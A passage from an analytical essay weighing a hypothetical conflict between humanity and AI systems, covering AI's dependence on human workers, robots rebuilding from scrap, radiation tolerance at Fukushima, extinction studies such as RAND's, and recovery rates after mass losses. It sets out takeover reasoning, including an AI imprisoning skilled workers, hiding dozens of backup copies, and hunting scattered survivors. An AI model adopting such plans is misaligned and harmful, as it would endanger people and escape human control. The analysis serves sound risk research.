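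A more general difficulty is that companies have a financial incentive to stop just short of full automation. Lee expects them to buy cheap, specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and to employ a person for the rest, such as carrying a box of parts to a fixed robot. In peacetime that person may cost very little compared with a robot that could do the same odd jobs, but if everyone died, the factory would stop because no one would be left to do them.

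Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will fill these gaps. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because they trained on a broad range of material. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern. If it does, the same robot could carry parts, repair the machine and work in an obscure supplier's plant that would not have been worth automating separately. Otherwise, ordinary competition could leave small human roles in thousands of places. An AI trying to become independent of people might pay to automate those roles anyway, so people could watch for automation that made no commercial sense.

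### How many people AI needs

In the debate, Cotra proposes measuring how many people it takes to sustain an AI population of a given size, and tracking the number over time. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Nobody has yet mapped the supply chain in enough detail to confirm this.

She also asks when AI might need only millions of robots and a thousand unskilled people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever the AI told them. Lee thinks AI could direct a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could replace everyone, if people put up with it. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the work is spread across so many places. Someone has to be at a mine in Chile, for example, and other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables.

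Employment figures support Lee's view of the present. TSMC has more than 80,000 employees and ASML more than 40,000. More than 14,000 people helped repair Ukraine's energy system in a single winter. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, excluding suppliers' staff. A smaller AI population would need fewer people, but not proportionally fewer, because a chip factory needs a minimum number of staff however few chips it makes.

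The number also depends on how long the AI systems have to last:

| Time the AI systems must last | People they would need today |
|---|---|
| A week | Grid operators, fuel drivers, some data centre technicians |
| A year | Also power-line crews, mechanics, and workers who make robot hands and batteries |
| Several decades | Also chipmakers, miners, and the people who make and repair their equipment |

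Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million people or a few thousand. An AI that depends on tens of millions of people in many countries has to keep much of the world economy going, and strikes or sabotage could hurt it badly. If it needed only 5,000, it could recruit willing helpers or imprison enough skilled workers in a few guarded places, and it would no longer need the rest of humanity. AI could reach that point well before it was fully self-sufficient, so a government that waited for the last human job to disappear would react too late.

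### Rebuilding from scrap

Some people in online debates think AI could survive the sudden death of all humans without a working supply chain. They imagine one human-level AI running on a chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. The robots would search abandoned houses, cars and data centres for parts, with nobody to stop them. Each chip and panel they salvaged would support another copy of the AI, and each robot they built from old parts would speed up the work. The first robots they built would not have to be very good, since students have built robots for about $20,000 that can do simple housework.

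Electricity would not be a serious obstacle. An H100 chip with its share of server and cooling uses about 34 kilowatt-hours a day, and two robots use about 20. In a sunny place, a kilowatt of panels yields about 4.8 kilowatt-hours a day, so the group would need

54 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 11 kilowatts of panels,

which might cover one or two house roofs. Today's most capable models do not fit on one chip, but a server with eight chips would still need only about 60 kilowatts of panels and the batteries of three electric cars.

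Sceptics reply that the grid would fail within days and that the robots would break down within weeks or months because there would be no trade to supply parts. One sceptic who had made the point about power conceded that an AI with its own solar panels could rebuild, though painfully and slowly. The argument about wear is harder to answer, because building a robot from salvaged car parts wears out the robots that do the work, and each home-made copy may be clumsier and less reliable than the last.

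Suppose a pair of robots can build one more robot a year, or half a robot each, and that 30% of robots fail each year. The fleet would grow at about 20% a year, double every three and a half years and take about 31 years to go from two robots to 1,000. The start would be risky. In a standard model of population growth with independent failures, the chance that the whole fleet dies out is

(0.3 ÷ 0.5)² = 36% with two robots

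(0.3 ÷ 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 0.6% with ten robots.

Tens of thousands of humanoid robots already exist, so a starting group of ten or more seems realistic. Declining quality could still undo the growth. If each generation failed 20% more often than the one before, the third generation of copies would fail at 0.3 × 1.2³ ≈ 52% a year. That is faster than the assumed rate of building, so the fleet would start to shrink. These rates are made up, because nobody has measured how quickly robots can build working robots from scrap.

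Even a growing fleet would eventually need new chips. Supporters of the scavenging idea point out that today's chip supply chain evolved to make chips cheaply, and that a simpler one might be enough. A beam of electrons can draw very fine circuits without ASML's complex machines. Chipmakers rarely use this method for mass production because drawing one wafer can take days or longer, but an AI with no deadline could build huge numbers of slow machines. Simpler lithography would remove only one of the hard parts, because the AI would still need pure silicon, specialised chemicals and equipment for hundreds of other steps.

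The AI would also have limited time, because its salvaged chips would slowly fail. At the 3% annual failure rate in Meta's newer data, about a fifth would still work after 50 years, or fewer if chips fail more often as they age. Storing some unused and running the others gently might add decades. One sceptic guessed, without a supporting calculation, that lasting robot production would take at least 300 to 3,000 years to restart. If so, the chips would almost certainly run out before production restarted.

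All of this assumes that nobody is left alive. In a war, human survivors would want the same panels and batteries, and could wreck an isolated site with hand tools. Scavenging might keep an AI running after it had killed everyone, but it would be a poor way to supply one that was still fighting people.

### What evidence would settle these disputes

Cotra and Lee largely agree about what to watch over the next few years. Cotra wants to see how fast robot hands improve and how many humanoids manufacturers make, and would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee would move his earlier if humanoids became numerous, cheap and easy to repair. They disagree about specialised machines. Cotra would count any automation of mines, power stations and chip factories as progress, while Lee expects such machines to leave the last 1% of tasks to a person. An annual survey of what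 people still do at TSMC and its suppliers would show whether those last tasks were disappearing.

Whether machines could survive by scavenging is disputed. To test this, researchers could lock a team of robots in a warehouse with scrap cars, appliances and solar panels, allow no deliveries, and record whether the robots built working copies faster than they broke down. A separate test could measure how much computing each robot needs. If one chip can control several robots, salvage might last for decades, but if each robot needs thousands of chips, the machines could run short long before they learned to make more.

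## Environments that one side can survive and the other cannot

Scavenging robots could work in places that would kill human survivors, because robots don't breathe, drink or farm. Some researchers argue that this difference puts humanity in danger even from AI that isn't trying to harm anyone. But most robots and computers also need fairly mild surroundings, and the factories that make their chips need cleaner air and water than people do.

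### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call this the human fragility argument. It concerns "prepotent" AI, which would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and which no group of people could stop. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can live only in a narrow range of conditions. They need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, a suitable temperature and air pressure, low radiation, and air and water free of poisons.
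2. Machines can work in a much wider range, including under the sea, in space and on Mars.
3. A prepotent AI would change conditions across the whole Earth.
4. Many such changes, if they built up over time, would push at least one condition outside the human range.
5. A prepotent AI would therefore probably make the Earth unliveable for people, unless its developers had worked hard to prevent this.

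The fourth step depends on how many conditions people need at once. Each might be likely to hold, but losing any one of them would be fatal. If a prepotent AI had a 5% chance of ruining each of seven conditions, and the chances were independent, the chance that it would ruin at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%.

The 5% figure is invented. Critch and Krueger don't give one. They accept that careful developers might keep the Earth habitable, but don't say how much care that would take.

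The argument does not fit this conflict very well. The machine side is not prepotent, because people can still bomb its power stations and data centres. It could become prepotent after winning, and the argument would then describe what might happen to the people it had defeated.

Critch and Krueger also compare an Earth remade by a prepotent AI to a planet picked at random, which people almost certainly couldn't live on. But the machine side would start with equipment that people designed for today's Earth. If a change dried up the rivers that cool power stations, the machine side would suffer too, at least until it built different equipment.

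Some of the conditions are also far harder to change than others. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ tonnes of oxygen, and burning fossil fuels uses roughly 4 × 10¹⁰ tonnes a year. At that rate the oxygen would last

(1.2 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁰) = 30,000 years.

An industry that burned enough fuel to threaten the oxygen supply would overheat the planet long before oxygen ran low. The case that it would threaten food and fresh water is much more convincing.

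### What ordinary machines can stand

Mars rovers are a poor guide to what a mass-produced robot can survive. NASA's Perseverance cost about $2.7 billion, and its main processor, a hardened version of a chip that Apple put in home computers in the late 1990s, could not run a modern AI model. An older rover, Opportunity, stopped communicating in 2018 when a dust storm blocked the light to its solar panels. Microsoft's underwater servers were not exposed to the sea either, because their capsule kept conditions inside suitable for them, much as a submarine does for its crew.

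Heat and cold also limit ordinary machines. Data centres usually aim to supply their servers with air at 18 to 27 °C, a narrower range than clothed people can live in. On 19 July 2022, when London reached 40 °C, cooling failures disrupted data centres run by Google and Oracle. Charging most lithium-ion batteries below freezing damages them, so a robot left outside in winter would have to warm its battery before recharging.

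Dust wears bearings, clogs filters and cuts solar power. Peters, Karthik and colleagues (2018), in *Urban Haze and Photovoltaics*, estimate that haze reduces the sunlight reaching solar panels by between 2.0% (Singapore) and 9.1% (Beijing). Ravindra (2017), in *Performance of a crystalline silicon photovoltaic power plant during sandstorms*, found that sandstorms noticeably reduced a solar plant's output, although its inverters kept working well.

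Machines can survive much more radiation than people can, and the difference is well measured. The gray (Gy) measures how much energy radiation leaves in each kilogram of material. For gamma rays, one gray is about equal to one sievert (Sv), the unit used for harm to people. A brief whole-body dose of about 4 Gy kills about half of people who get no treatment.

Semiconductors are the parts of a robot most vulnerable to radiation, and processors and image sensors tolerate about 50 Sv (Kawatsuma, *Radiation Tolerance of Robots*, Japan Atomic Energy Agency presentation, 2016). In one test, four commercial cameras failed at doses between 141 and 224 Gy (Asama, *Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power*, 2024). Specially hardened parts can tolerate thousands of times more. Tokyo Tech describes a Wi-Fi chip that still worked after 500,000 Gy,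 and *Irradiation Test Progress for the ITER Maintenance Robot* (Noguchi, Anzai and colleagues) gives a catalogue figure of 2 million Gy for a camera meant for use in a fusion reactor.

| Hazard | Unprotected person | Ordinary machine | Specially built machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humid heat | Young, healthy people begin to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C | Servers usually get air at 18–27 °C | Sealed, cooled cases allow work in hotter places |
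| Cold | Can die within hours | Most lithium-ion batteries should not charge below 0 °C | Mars rovers with heaters survive nights below −80 °C |
| Ionising radiation | About 4 Gy kills half of those untreated | Processors and image sensors tolerate about 50 Sv (Kawatsuma); cameras fail at 141–224 Gy (Asama) | A Wi-Fi chip works after 500,000 Gy (Tokyo Tech) |
| No oxygen | Brain damage after 4–6 minutes | Motors and batteries keep working; diesel generators and gas turbines stop | Spacecraft run on solar or nuclear power |
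| Dust | Harms the lungs; a mask helps | Haze cuts sunlight on panels by 2.0–9.1% (Peters and colleagues) | Seals protect joints, but panels still need cleaning |
| Salt and water | Can swim in the sea but not drink from it | Seawater short-circuits and corrodes electronics | Robot submarines work kilometres down |

An ordinary robot clearly does better than a person when there is no oxygen or when both are exposed to radiation. In heat, cold and flood, the side with better shelter and a more reliable power supply would have the advantage.

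### The robots at Fukushima Daiichi

Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant has been a test for robots in a place that people can hardly enter. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. Scientific American's *Robot measures radiation at Fukishima Daiichi site, verdict unclear* reports that American PackBots, the first robots to enter the reactor buildings, had been in Japan for about a month before they went in. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had held them back for fear that heat and radiation would disable them. People did some of the most dangerous jobs instead. A local councillor told Fortune (2013) that untrained labourers scooped up highly radioactive water with dustpans, dashing in and out to limit their exposure.

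Radiation was not the main problem for robots at first. Of the more than 20 used in the emergency response, two failed to return, neither because of radiation. Thick walls blocked radio signals, so engineers gave a Japanese robot called Quince a communication cable. *Japan's Robots* reports that the first Quince was lost when its cable snapped. TEPCO (2016) lists automatic cable winding and backup radio among the lessons from using Quince.

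Robots had more trouble with radiation the closer they got to the melted fuel. Defense One's *These Robots Are Stranded Inside a Nuclear Disaster* (2015) describes two snake-like robots that TEPCO sent into the No. 1 reactor in April 2015. One got stuck after about 10 metres. The other finished its task, but TEPCO abandoned it after radiation damaged its camera. By March 2016, five robots had failed to return from the reactors, according to Fortune (2016).

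In February 2017 a scorpion-shaped robot failed inside the No. 2 reactor because of a technical flaw. Nuclear Engineering International reports that it had sent back a reading of 210 Sv per hour. Such readings are uncertain, but at that rate a deadly dose would build up in

4 ÷ 210 × 60 ≈ 1.1 minutes for a person

50 ÷ 210 × 60 ≈ 14 minutes for an ordinary processor.

A robot could therefore work where a person would receive a deadly dose almost at once, but perhaps for only a quarter of an hour. Engineers can extend this time. After testing Quince's parts, they set its working limit at about 150 Sv, which would have allowed 43 minutes.

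Robots' sensors may fail first, some without warning. Vanderbilt School of Engineering's *After Fukushima, Vanderbilt researchers study radiation’s effects on robots* (2014) describes tests of three distance sensors under gamma radiation. The infrared sensor became unreliable, and the sonar's readings varied before it failed. The laser's readings didn't change until it suddenly stopped at a low dose. One remedy is to carry spare sensors. In Asama's test, software combined the pictures from four cameras into a single view from above, and kept producing it as the cameras failed one by one, using those that remained.

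Asama attributes the losses to communication failures, operator mistakes, the use of prototypes, and unfamiliar surroundings, as well as radiation. In August 2024, wrongly arranged pipes delayed TEPCO's first attempt to collect melted fuel. The video feed failed the next month, according to ABC News' *A glitch halts again Telesco the robot's attempt to get a sample*.

The clean-up is still very slow. Robots have removed about 0.9 grams of the hundreds of tonnes of melted fuel in the reactors, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). TEPCO began another survey of the No. 2 reactor in October 2026, and expects to collect several more grams after removal begins next year. A robot arm designed for this reactor is 18 metres long and weighs 4.6 tonnes, but can lift only 10 kilograms.

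People operated most of these robots from a distance. Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, a South Korean news report, says that Japan's government and TEPCO now plan to use robots controlled directly by AI. Such robots could keep working after a cable snapped. But a robot that made its own decisions would need a powerful processor on board, and processors are among the parts that radiation damages first. The machine side could keep the processor behind shielding and send commands by cable, but then a snapped cable would cut off the robot, as happened to Quince.

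Ordinary robots have a more useful advantage over people where radiation is lower than inside a melted reactor. Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026) gives readings of up to 3 to 5 millisieverts per hour on the floor that holds the No. 2 reactor's spent fuel, where TEPCO uses a remote-controlled crane. At the higher rate, a worker would reach 20 millisieverts, the average yearly limit for nuclear workers, in four hours. An ordinary processor could last 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. In a war, people might ignore the limit. An eight-hour shift there would slightly raise a worker's risk of cancer but wouldn't cause immediate illness.

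### Disease and the workers machines need

Robots do not catch human diseases, and many poisons that kill people have no effect on motors. An epidemic could still slow the machine side by removing the people who make its parts. In 2021, COVID-19 outbreaks and lockdowns closed factories in South-East Asia that package chips and make car parts. Toyota cut its planned worldwide production for September by 40%, partly because of these closures. If AI still needs tens of millions of human workers, as Cotra and Lee guess, a severe epidemic could cut off the machine side's chip supply even if every robot kept working.

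Disease becomes a greater danger to humanity as machines need fewer human workers, because the machine side could more easily isolate a smaller workforce from an epidemic.

Machines are vulnerable to something like disease, because a fault in shared software can spread through a whole fleet. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. People recovered most of them within days, often by restarting each machine by hand. If a fleet of robots crashed the same way, there might be nobody to restart them.

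### Losing farmland to machine industry

People could also lose their food supply without any attack. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which this happens although nobody sets out to exterminate humanity. Robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all paid work and become most of the world's consumers and voters. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines then earn more than crops, so landowners cover farmland with them. Pollution that harms people but not machines also increases in some regions. Machines kill some violent protesters, but most people die of starvation or other side effects within a few years.

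Covering enough farmland to cause worldwide famine would take an enormous amount of industry. The panels for a 100 MW data centre would cover about 10 square kilometres, so panels for all the world's data centres, at 55 GW, would cover about 5,500. The world has roughly 16 million square kilometres of cropland. Panels on a tenth of it would supply

1,600,000 ÷ 10 × 0.1 GW = 16,000 GW,

or about 290 times as much as data centres use now. Demand would reach that level in about eight years if it doubled every year, or 41 years if it doubled every five. Machines would also have good reason to build in deserts first, where sunlight is stronger and land is cheaper.

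Water shortages could come much sooner, at least near large factories. During a drought in 2021, Taiwan's government stopped irrigating tens of thousands of hectares of farmland, partly to save water for industry, including chip factories. It compensated the farmers, and people could still buy food from elsewhere. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people have already lost the votes and money that would secure such help. The danger in the story comes more from this loss than from the solar panels, and a similar loss might follow a military defeat.

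The story's assumption that pollution would not harm machines is also only partly true. Haze reduces the output of solar panels. Power Systems Design's *Coal Pollution is Cutting Solar Power Output, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a study of more than 140,000 solar installations that found significant losses from coal plant pollution. Sulphur gases can corrode circuit boards, and tiny particles can ruin chips during manufacture. The machine side could filter the air in its factories, but it would still have a reason to control some kinds of pollution outside.

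### Darkened skies

A large nuclear war could deprive both humans and machines of sunlight. Smoke from burning cities might rise into the upper atmosphere and block the sun for years, an effect known as nuclear winter. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, cites estimates by Xia and colleagues that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Famine would cause most of these deaths.

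In *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (2025), Shi, Montes and colleagues simulated how 150 million tonnes of soot would affect maize harvests, including the effect of the extra ultraviolet light that would reach the ground as the ozone layer thinned. In *The Impact of Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios on Renewable Energy Production* (2024), Varne, Blouin and colleagues used a climate model with the same amount of soot to estimate how much sunlight would reach existing solar farms and how strong the wind would be at wind farms. Wind power depends on the cube of wind speed, so a 20% drop in speed cuts power by about half.

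| Supply | Modelled loss with 150 million tonnes of soot |
|---|---|
| Maize, worldwide | 80% |
| Solar power in northern countries outside the tropics | 80–100% |
| Solar power in the tropics | About 55% |
| Wind power in northern countries outside the tropics | About 35% |
| Wind power in the tropics | About 60% |
| Wind and solar power together, worldwide | 59% in the first full year |

Maize would take 7 to 12 years to recover, depending on the amount of soot, and wind and solar power would take 10 to 11 years. A regional war that produced 5 million tonnes of soot would cut the maize harvest by only 7%.

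Scientists disagree about how much soot a war would produce. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a research summary written with help from ALLFED, says that published views on nuclear winter range from impossible to guaranteed, depending on how well researchers think modern cities would burn. Researchers connected with Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expect milder effects, but other scientists cannot easily check their work because the data and code are hard to obtain. Many of the more severe forecasts rely on the same few climate simulations. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds that fires and their smoke are among the most uncertain steps in estimating those effects. It also says that some earlier studies assumed countries would use all their weapons, when about half is more likely.

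Estimates of deaths also depend on what people do afterwards. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop and that people would adapt very little. Other research finds that cooperation, continued trade and new sources of food could prevent many of the famine deaths, possibly all. These measures would be much harder during a war with AI, when ships, ports and power stations might already be under attack.

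A machine side that relied on solar power would be badly short of electricity. A 100 MW data centre that needs 500 MW of panels in normal times would need about 1,100 MW in the tropics and at least 2,500 MW in most northern countries. In the worst-hit places, no number of panels would be enough. But wind and solar supply only about 5% of the world's energy today, so a side that held gas fields, coal mines or nuclear plants could keep many of its computers running.

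People can't switch away from crops so easily. Stored grain might feed everyone for a little over six months, but harvests would take years to recover. Varne and colleagues calculate that feeding everyone on bacteria grown on natural gas would take 90% to 115% of the gas the world now uses. People would then need gas for food while the machine side needed it for electricity. Cold would make things harder for both sides, since frozen ground could burst water pipes and robots would struggle to charge outdoors.

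Blocking the sun would be a poor way for people to defeat solar-powered machines. It might shut down isolated groups of robots with no other power source, but it would also destroy most of humanity's harvest.

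## Which side can lose more and still recover

Humanity could probably recover from losing more than 99.9% of its people, because a few thousand survivors with farmland could raise children and teach them to farm. Machines cannot yet recover from so few survivors, because they would need working mines, power stations and chip factories, which a much smaller loss could shut down permanently. But if enough of that industry survived, machines could replace their losses many times faster than people could.

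### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, examines whether AI could wipe out humanity, leaving aside whether it would want to. Vermeer, who led the study and describes it in Scientific American, worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this by examining nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

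Researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland. Even attacks on the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

Vermeer found pathogens harder to dismiss and calls them a plausible extinction threat, but expects some communities to isolate themselves, so AI would have to find and kill those people separately. The report is more cautious. As quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely and could not rule it out. The team also warns that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would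 almost certainly shut down".

The climate route came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. But some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and the team concluded that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. It called this a true extinction threat, though AI's role was unclear. Anyone who tried it would have to manufacture the gases on an enormous scale without international monitors finding out.

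A peer-reviewed survey, *Extinction of the human species*, also concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. It cites a pair of researchers who consider full extinction from engineered diseases extremely unlikely, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk as high as 1 in 30 this century. There is too little evidence to place much confidence in either estimate. Both the survey and the RAND report treat combinations of threats as a greater concern than single ones.

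The RAND team concluded that AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all four of these:

1. the goal of causing extinction
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
4. the ability to keep operating without human maintenance.

In an open war, the machine side would already control some physical systems, but hiding would be much harder. A plan that needed years of secret manufacturing would be difficult to carry out while people were bombing its factories. The machine side would also still need human workers, as AI does today. Recovery depends on the number of survivors, so RAND's focus on killing is relevant here, although the Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND should have measured loss of control instead.

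### How fast each side could grow back

Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To return to 8 billion, they would have to multiply 10,000 times. At a steady growth rate g, that takes

t = ln(10,000) ÷ g = 9.21 ÷ 0.02 ≈ 460 years

if the population grows by 2% a year. A machine population that doubled every year would need

log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 years.

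| Share lost | People, growing 2% a year | Machines, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 years | 1 year |
| 90% | 115 years | 3.3 years |
| 99% | 230 years | 6.6 years |
| 99.99% | 460 years | 13.3 years |

In the 13 years that machines needed to recover from the worst of these losses, 800,000 people would become only about a million.

A growth rate of 2% is optimistic for people who have lost modern medicine. World population growth peaked just above that rate in the late 1960s. It averaged a little under 1% a year between the first billion people, in about 1804, and the eighth, in 2022. At that average rate, the recovery would take about 970 years. Small groups have sometimes grown faster. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, points out that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800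 years ago. That implies average growth of 1.3% to 1.7% a year, although they could trade with the larger societies they lived in.

The rate for machines is a forecast. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used standard data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Using input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other, Binder calculated how fast the whole economy could grow if labour were free. Binder told Forethought, a research group, that the result holds even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

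The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter already grows about this fast. It has doubled every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. But that growth depends on the whole human economy, so we can't use it to estimate how fast machines would multiply on their own.

Annual doubling is harder if robots wear out. If 30% failed each year, as in the earlier example, the industry would have to build about one new robot a year for every existing one, 0.69 for growth and 0.30 for replacements. But even much slower growth would be faster than human reproduction. Machines that doubled every five years would recover from a 99.99% loss in 66 years.

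The formula assumes that what survives is a small working copy of what existed before, which is roughly true for people. If deaths were spread evenly, 800,000 survivors would include 100,000 to 200,000 subsistence farmers, using Rodriguez's estimate that the world has 1 to 2 billion. The assumption is false for machines, because the same loss would leave 500 of the world's 5 million industrial robots, most of them bolted to the floors of different factories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, of which about 1,500 would remain. Those chips could run some 22,000 digital workers at the ratio used earlier. The workers would have the knowledge to make chips, but no chip factory and few robots to do physical work.

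### How few people are enough

Below some size, a population shrinks even when it has plenty of food. People have trouble finding partners of the right age, and more children have closely related parents. Chance also matters more. In a group of 40, one bad winter or a run of baby boys can leave too few women to replace the people who die. These problems get worse as the group shrinks, a cycle biologists call an extinction vortex. *World ships* (2020), a study of spacecraft that would carry people for centuries, describes a simulation in which a village that started with 1,000 people entered this cycle after a random catastrophe killed many of those who could have had children.

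Most estimates of the smallest viable human population come from plans for space travel. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year journey, tracking each crew member's age, fertility and family relationships. They ran each version 100 times and included a disaster that affected 30% of the crew. A starting crew of 50 people, made up of 25 couples who avoided all inbreeding, died out in about half the runs. A starting crew of 98 survived every run.

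Those 98 people would have to follow strict rules about when and with whom they could have children. The simulation also left out mutation and some other genetic processes, so the researchers treat 98 as a lower limit. Marin nevertheless told Euronews (2018) that 98 survivors of a catastrophe on Earth could carry enough genetic diversity to rebuild the population.

The anthropologist Cameron Smith reached a far higher figure. Smith's *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014) calls a few hundred people "significantly too low" and recommends 14,000 to 44,000 for a voyage of about 150 years. Smith wanted the population to be near 10,000 on arrival, after at least one severe catastrophe. Survivors on Earth might manage with fewer because, unlike travellers on a ship, they could move away from a drought or an epidemic. But they would not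 have been selected for health or a balanced mix of ages.

Estimates for animals fall between these two figures. Conservation biologists often use the 50/500 rule, under which a population needs the genetic equivalent of 50 breeding individuals to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep its ability to adapt. Because many individuals leave few or no offspring, the total population has to be perhaps five to ten times as large. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites a review of 102 vertebrate populations that found a median minimum of 5,816 adults. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, reports that some researchers want to double the numbers in the 50/500 rule, while others think they are high enough.

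The higher figures are probably safety margins, and smaller populations would not necessarily die out. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* uses simulations to study why the Neanderthals disappeared. In these simulations, inbreeding at levels seen in modern humans threatened almost none of the populations that began with 100 or more individuals. *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest*, in Smithsonian Magazine, reports on a genetic study that proposes our ancestors once fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals. Vermeer's figure of a few thousand people therefore seems reasonable, if they can live near one another.

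### Would 800,000 survivors stay above the threshold?

Rodriguez examined this case and thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely, even with wrecked infrastructure and a damaged climate. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Her minimum for genetic diversity is much lower, at 100 to 1,000 people, but survivors would also face failed harvests, disease and natural disasters.

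Her main reason for optimism is that scattered groups would fail separately. Suppose the survivors formed 800 groups of 1,000, and each had a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates were independent, the chance of losing all of them would be

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000.

In a war the groups' fates would be linked, because the same enemy might hunt them all. If the machine side had a 10% chance of being able to find and kill every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 10%, however many groups there were. To have that ability, it would need enough working drones, fuel and spare parts after the society that supplied them had collapsed.

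Survivors who hid in very small groups would have to find one another within a generation. Rodriguez calculates that if 800,000 people lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Cars might work for five to ten years before stored fuel went bad. Survivors could also use radios or signal fires, but these could reveal their location to a machine enemy.

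People who had always relied on shops might lack the skills to feed themselves. Rodriguez mentions the Franklin expedition, whose crew of more than 100 died in a part of the Arctic where Inuit lived successfully. Leftover food and tools would give 800,000 survivors time to learn, probably more than a decade, before the supplies became unusable. But the RAND report warns that a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

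### Why an industry needs a minimum size

*Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) estimates that a Mars colony would need at least 110 people to do all the necessary work. The estimate is rough and ignores genetics. The method is useful here because it also applies to machines.

A colony survives if the work each member has to do takes less time than the member has. Someone living alone would have to run every industry, which is impossible. In a group, people share buildings and equipment and can specialise. Reduced to a single activity, Salotti's condition is

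r ÷ n^α < c, so n > (r ÷ c)^(1/α),

where r is the working time a lone member would need, c is the time that member has, n is the size of the group, and α measures how much the group saves by sharing.

Suppose a lone robot would need 1,000 times its available working time to make everything it uses. If α is 0.5, the recovery threshold is 1,000², or one million robots. If α is 0.6, the threshold falls to 100,000, and if α is 0.4, it rises to about 32 million. These values are invented, but they show that a modest change in how well robots share work changes the threshold by a factor of about 300, which is why nobody can yet give a useful figure for the machine side.

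Below the threshold, the robots would have more work than they could do. Some of it, such as making bearings or repairing a power station, would be neglected, and machines would wear out faster than the fleet replaced them. Each remaining robot would then have even more to do.

Machines have some advantages in this calculation. Salotti assumes that 31% of settlers' total time is available for work, after sleep, rest and an allowance for children and the old. A robot working 20 hours a day would work 83% of the time. About half of the work in the 110-person colony goes to raising children, health care and other social needs. Machines would have no children to raise, but they would need mines, chip factories and many other industries that a farming village doesn't need.

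### What copies protect

Copying protects an AI system's software and skills extremely well. Even a very large model fits on a few hard drives. If the machine side hid 50 copies in different places, and people had an independent 80% chance of destroying each one, the chance of losing them all would be

0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.00001, or about 1 in 70,000.

An AI system that lost 99% of its running copies would lose working capacity but no expertise. When a surgeon or an engineer dies, training a replacement takes many years. Human knowledge survives in books, but people have to learn it again.

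A backup is useless without a working computer. Salotti gives about ten years as the usual lifetime of computers, robots and vehicles, which is one reason equipment brought from Earth counts for little in the model. Well-treated AI chips might last several times longer. Storage media also decay, so someone has to copy the files to new drives every so often. A backup left in a bunker would probably last a few decades at most.

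Backups save only what somebody recorded. An attack could destroy what robots had learned about running a factory since the last backup, or knowledge of the factory's quirks stored only in its own control computers. Identical copies may also share a flaw that people could exploit in all of them.

People have the opposite strength. Their skills die with them, but they can make new people without a factory.

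### How concentrated each side is

AI computing is much more concentrated than the human population. A data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI at one point listed as the largest known, had computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s, nearly 5% of the world total of 15 million given above. The largest city, Jakarta, has about 42 million people, or 0.5% of humanity.

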